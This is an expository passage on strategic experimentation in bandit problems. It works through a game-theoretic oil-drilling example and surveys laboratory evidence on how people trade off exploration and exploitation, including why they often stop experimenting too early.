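Suppose two companies take turns choosing whether to drill a well at a new site or work an old field. Drilling a well means giving up 4 million dollars of income from the old field. At a good site one well in five yields 50 million dollars, and at a bad site none does. The companies discount by 5% per round and start with a probability p = 0.5 that the site is good. If both see every result, they drill nine wells in total at a bad site before they stop, as one company alone would. This total is the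 same in every equilibrium, though the order in which they drill can vary. To maximise their joint profit, they would drill twelve wells at a bad site before stopping.

When companies can see each other drill but not the results, a company that has struck oil keeps drilling, so a rival who sees it drill again infers that it may have succeeded and becomes more willing to drill. A company can exploit this by drilling one more well after a failure, hoping that the rival will drill too and that the rival's next move will reveal what the rival found. Renault and colleagues define an encouragement cut-off at which the cost of one more well equals the value of learning from two. In the example, this cut-off is 0.080, compared with 0.122 for a company whose own well is the only one at stake and 0.071 for the joint optimum.

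Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in the revised version of *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, prove that keeping results private never reduces the total number of experiments. The two companies cannot encourage each other to drill forever, however. If both kept drilling, each would eventually conclude that the other would drill whatever it had found. Each would then learn nothing from the other's drilling and would stop because its own wells were dry.

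The results are sharper for pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises, with beliefs that Renault and colleagues call reasonable. Under these beliefs, when a company returns to the old field, its rival concludes that the company's earlier wells were dry. If the players start above the lone player's cut-off and the arm is bad, the number of experiments is at least the joint optimum minus two and at most twice the joint optimum. In the example that is between 10 and 24 wells. The upper limit is tight, because for some parameters the total comes arbitrarily close to double the optimum.

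When results are public, the prior and the payoffs determine the exact number of failed experiments, which is at most the joint optimum, but when results are hidden they determine only a range, most of which lies above the optimum. The two players may also hold different beliefs, since each knows its own results and has to guess the other's. There is then no single value of I to put into a formula like (I − k0)/(N − 1), and each player's estimate depends on what it thinks the other's strategy is. Renault and colleagues consider a complete description of the equilibria out of reach.

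In the drilling example, no pure equilibrium with reasonable beliefs exists for priors between about 0.10 and 0.14, so the companies must randomise and the limits of 10 and 24 do not apply. Other beliefs allow other totals. In one equilibrium, each company drills nine wells as if it were alone, and only after that does its next choice reveal whether it has found oil. The two companies then drill 18 wells in total at a bad site, but if either makes an unexpected move, even a return to the old field, its rival drills for ever.

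The predictions also depend on whether the players can communicate. Renault and colleagues compare their model with a 2015 one by Paul Heidhues, Sven Rady and Philipp Strack, in which players can send each other messages at no cost. A player who knows that the arm is good has no reason to lie about it, and the players can reach the joint optimum if they start out optimistic enough. Ruling out messages prevents communication only if time passes in discrete steps, because in continuous time players could signal their results by switching rapidly between the arms.

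## People choosing between arms in the laboratory

The diners and prospectors so far have updated their beliefs without error and followed the best strategy. Economists and psychologists have paid volunteers to make similar choices, to test whether people experiment more when an arm looks better and whether they experiment more when they know less about it.

### An urn and a partner

Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009), in *Be My Guinea Pig*, gave 52 students a choice between a safe payment and three draws from an urn of 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Each red ball drawn paid $5. The students played 20 rounds in pairs. Each round had two periods with the same urn, and each student saw what the other drew. One member of each pair had a safe payment of $8 and the other had $4 or $12, and both knew this.

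A student who thinks every proportion of red balls is equally likely expects $7.50 from the urn. If the safe payment is $8, drawing from the urn costs her 50 cents, and her incentive to experiment is 1.63/0.50, or about 3.3. If the safe payment is $12, her incentive is only 0.07. Seeing three draws raises her expected second-period payment by $1.25 if the safe payment is $8, and by nothing if it is $12. A student offered $8 should therefore draw if her partner is offered $12 and won't draw. If her partner is offered $4 and will draw anyway, she should take the $8 and watch, because three more draws would raise her expected second-period payment by only another 14 cents, less than the 50 cents she would give up.

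| Own safe payment | Partner's safe payment | Predicted first choice | Share who chose the urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $8 | Urn | 95% |
| $8 | $12 | Urn | 47% |
| $8 | $4 | Safe | 22% |
| $12 | $8 | Safe | 2% |

Some students with an $8 payment drew from the urn, which purely myopic students would never do, so they clearly valued the information. But more than half of those who should have drawn did not. Failing to draw with a $12 partner costs 75 cents on average, and drawing needlessly with a $4 partner costs 36 cents. The students erred more often where the error cost more, whereas random mistakes would be more common where they cost less. Boyce and colleagues conclude that the students undervalued information.

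When only one member of a pair drew, it was the predicted one at least 96% of the time. This is weaker evidence of strategic thinking than it looks, because the figure would have been about 98% if all the students had chosen independently at the rates in the table. The $4 and $12 students had an easy choice, which makes that figure so high.

Nobody told the students how the proportion of red balls was chosen. Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, object that the students' priors, or a dislike of unknown odds, could therefore explain the results. A small difference in priors would be enough. A student who expected 46% red balls instead of 50%, and was just as unsure, would be right to keep the $8. So would a student who expected 50% but held that belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten draws, since three more would then be worth only 22 cents.

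In the second period the students responded to what they had seen. The share choosing the urn jumped most, by 27 to 42 percentage points, at the number of red balls where Bayes' rule changes the best choice. But students who had drawn from the urn in the first period were about 20 points more likely to choose it again, whatever they had drawn.

### How long people keep trying

In the exponential bandit (the prospector's problem), one success proves that the risky arm is good. Experimenters can therefore measure people's willingness to experiment by how long they keep choosing that arm without a success.

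Hoelzemann and Klein ran this game with 100 subjects in Sydney. The safe arm paid 10 points a second. A good risky arm paid 2,500 points every 100 seconds on average, or 25 a second, and the experimenters told subjects the risky arm was good with probability 0.5. Each game ended at a random moment, after 120 seconds on average, which has the same effect on the best strategy as discounting. The hurdle for the incentive to experiment is 100/120, or 0.83, and the cut-off belief is 0.233. Someone playing alone should give up on the risky arm after 119 seconds without a success, while a myopic player would give up after 41.

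In the control treatment, subjects sat in groups of two or three and could see one another's results, but the quality of each person's arm was independent of the others', so each subject faced a one-player problem.

| Belief that the arm is good | Best share of time on the risky arm | Observed, groups of two | Observed, groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.36 to 0.5 | 100% | 90% | 93% |
| 0.23 to about 0.35 | 100% | 78% | 78% |
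| Below 0.23 | 0% | 66–70% | 76% |

Across all games, subjects used the risky arm 82% of the time in groups of two and 84% in groups of three, compared with theoretical predictions of 82% and 85%. These averages are close, but subjects erred in both directions. They experimented less as their beliefs fell, as predicted, but the decline was far more gradual than the predicted drop from 100% to zero. The bottom row probably exaggerates the excess experimentation, because a subject's belief falls below 0.23 only after two minutes of unsuccessful experimenting. Subjects who gave up early never reached that row, and only two of the six games lasted long enough for anyone to reach it.

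Subjects first left the risky arm after about 76 seconds on average, by which time a subject who had used only that arm would have held a belief of 0.32. This probably overestimates their cut-off, since many games ended before the more patient subjects had switched. In any case, the error of stopping at 0.32 instead of 0.233 lowers the expected payoff by only about 25 points out of 1,621, or 25 Australian cents.

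Hudja and Woods (2024), in *Exploration versus exploitation*, tested optimism more directly by changing the prior. They also varied the safe payoff and the discount factor. Subjects responded to all three in the predicted direction, but less than predicted to the prior and the safe payoff, and they typically explored less than the theory predicts. With Hoelzemann and Klein's parameter values, raising the prior from 0.5 to 0.6 should add 41 seconds to the time a player continues without success, and cutting the safe payoff from 10 to 8 should add 35.

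In an older experiment, Banks, Olson and Porter (1997) found no effect of either the discount rate or the value of information. Hudja and Woods (2024) argue in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* that its design made it hard to tell how long subjects were willing to explore. Their own experiment let subjects switch arms at almost any moment, which made it easier to see when they gave up.

### When a partner's results count

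In Hoelzemann and Klein's other treatment, all members of a group had arms of the same quality, so each could learn from the others. At beliefs between 0.23 and about 0.35, the share of time on the risky arm fell from 78% to 51% in both group sizes. Subjects also first left the risky arm earlier. Even if everyone had used it continuously until then, the belief at that point would have been about 0.41 in groups of two and 0.36 in groups of three, compared with 0.32 in the control treatment.

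This is free-riding, and subjects sometimes did it too soon. At beliefs above about 0.36, the risky arm is the best choice whatever the others do, yet subjects used it only 68% of the time in groups of two and 63% in groups of three. They still gained from one another's results, with average payoffs of 1,236 points against 1,031 in groups of two, and 1,420 against 981 in groups of three.

In the best equilibrium for the group, everybody experiments until the belief reaches 0.233, and then everybody stops. But in groups of two, exactly one person was experimenting 63% of the time, against 20% in the control treatment, and subjects switched arms about four times as often. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that subjects liked the idea of taking turns.

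### Knowing less about an arm with the same average

*Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information* points out that when two arms have the same average payoff, the one a player knows less about is the better choice only if she will choose again.

Psychologists use the horizon task to study how people choose between two arms, presented as slot machines. *Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration* describes a typical version. One machine pays 40 or 60 points on average, and the other's average is 4 to 30 points higher or lower. Individual payoffs vary around each average with a standard deviation of 8. The experimenter tells subjects that one machine is always better and that the averages stay fixed within a game. The first four plays are forced and show subjects either two results from each machine, or one from one machine and three from the other. Subjects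 then choose freely, once in short games and six times in long ones.

In short games a player should consider only the expected payoff, but in long ones she should add a bonus to the machine she has seen once. If she has no prior opinion and two choices left, the bonus is about 1.3 points, so she should try that machine first unless its observed average is lower by more than that. The bonus is larger with six choices left.

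*The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* finds that people are more likely to choose the less-known machine, which they have seen only once, when six choices remain than when one remains. They have seen the same kind of evidence in both cases, and only the use they can make of new information differs, so a dislike of uncertainty or a pessimistic prior cannot explain the shift.

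In *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, subjects were modestly more likely to choose the machine with the lower expected value when they had more choices ahead. They did so on 33% of first free choices when they had one choice, 39% when they had six and 38% when they had eleven. These figures combine two kinds of exploration, because subjects with more choices ahead moved towards the less-known machine and also chose more randomly. The theory for a single player with known beliefs does not predict the added randomness.

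*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (2026) compared three accounts of how 194 participants explored when choosing between tables of cards. The account based on their uncertainty about each table predicted their choices best, ahead of the one based on how much they could expect to learn from it. Participants kept returning to the tables that were harder to learn about. An optimal player would not always do this, since a table can remain uncertain because each trial of it reveals little.

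Anderson (2001), in *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, asked subjects to state the Gittins index, or break-even value, of an unknown arm. In his test of attitudes to uncertainty, the stated indexes were too low, and they did not respond to small changes in the mean and variance of the prior in the way that a dislike of uncertainty predicts. The errors changed only with the number of rounds left. Gentry and Viscusi (2026), in *Behavioral Impediments to Beneficial Experimentation*, have registered a trial to measure how much people will pay for more information about uncertain treatments, and whether this depends on the precision of their existing estimates. The trial is due to end on December 31, 2026.

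### Why people stop too early

The evidence that risk aversion causes people to experiment too little has weakened. Risk aversion could have this effect because the risky arm's payoffs vary and the safe arm's do not. Hudja's early analysis of the exponential bandit, in *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, estimated that risk aversion contributed to early stopping. In the published paper, Hudja and Woods conclude that it was probably not the cause. Anderson's first experiment gave every arm the same risk around its average and charged nothing for searching, and subjects still experimented too little. Hoelzemann and Klein measured their subjects' risk attitudes and found no effect on behaviour.

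Impatience does not easily explain these results either. Hoelzemann and Klein paid subjects after the session, so earning points earlier in a game did not bring the money sooner. The chance that a game could end at any moment might still have discouraged exploration, but Hudja and Woods's results suggest it did not. Anderson tested whether people overweight the present payoff and rejected this as the main cause because the estimated bias changed over time, whereas the model requires it to be constant. Impatience may still explain some differences between people. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports this correlation in the horizon task.

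Ambiguity aversion, in Anderson's sense, is a dislike of uncertainty about an arm's average payoff. An ambiguity-averse person treats the unknown arm as if its mean were lower, which makes experimenting seem less worthwhile. Pourbabaee's *Robust Bandit* shows in theory that the more ambiguity-averse she is, the more optimistic she must be about the arm before she tries it. She should also pay more than others to be told the arm's true average, because that removes the uncertainty without her having to play the arm. Anderson found both effects in the same experiment, where subjects' indexes were too low and the prices they offered for information were too high. Risk aversion, impatience and random error do not produce that combination. The main evidence against this explanation is that subjects did not respond to changes in variance, and Anderson suspects that mental shortcuts also played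 a part.

Errors in updating beliefs can lead people to experiment too much or too little. Hudja's early estimates included conservatism, the tendency to change one's beliefs too little after new evidence. A conservative player in an exponential bandit becomes pessimistic too slowly and so should experiment for too long, but most subjects stopped too early. In another of Hudja's experiments, people tried out a reform either alone or by majority vote. Both individuals and groups stopped too early, and extra treatments suggested that updating errors and risk aversion were unlikely causes.

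The remaining explanation is that subjects have mistaken beliefs about exploration itself, which is consistent with Hudja and Woods's results. *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* raises a related possibility. Its subjects leaned towards the uncertain machine when they were trying to avoid losses, and their choices fitted a prior that was pessimistic about gains and optimistic about losses. Such pessimism would lower the incentive to experiment with an unknown arm that pays gains, but subjects in Hudja and Woods's experiment would have had to disregard the prior they were given.

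None of these explanations easily accounts for behaviour when every arm is unknown. According to Hudja and Woods's survey, people then explore too much, choosing arms that are worse on current evidence more often than they should. In one of their experiments, since published as *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit* (2025), subjects chose between two arms whose success rates could be anything from 0 to 1, with a 4% chance after each choice that the game would end. The largest group of subjects behaved like simple reinforcement learners with a bias towards the arm they had used last, and choices were more random when the two arms looked about equally good. Hudja and Woods suggest that people may undervalue information in both settings, and that with several unknown arms this randomness makes them explore unintentionally.
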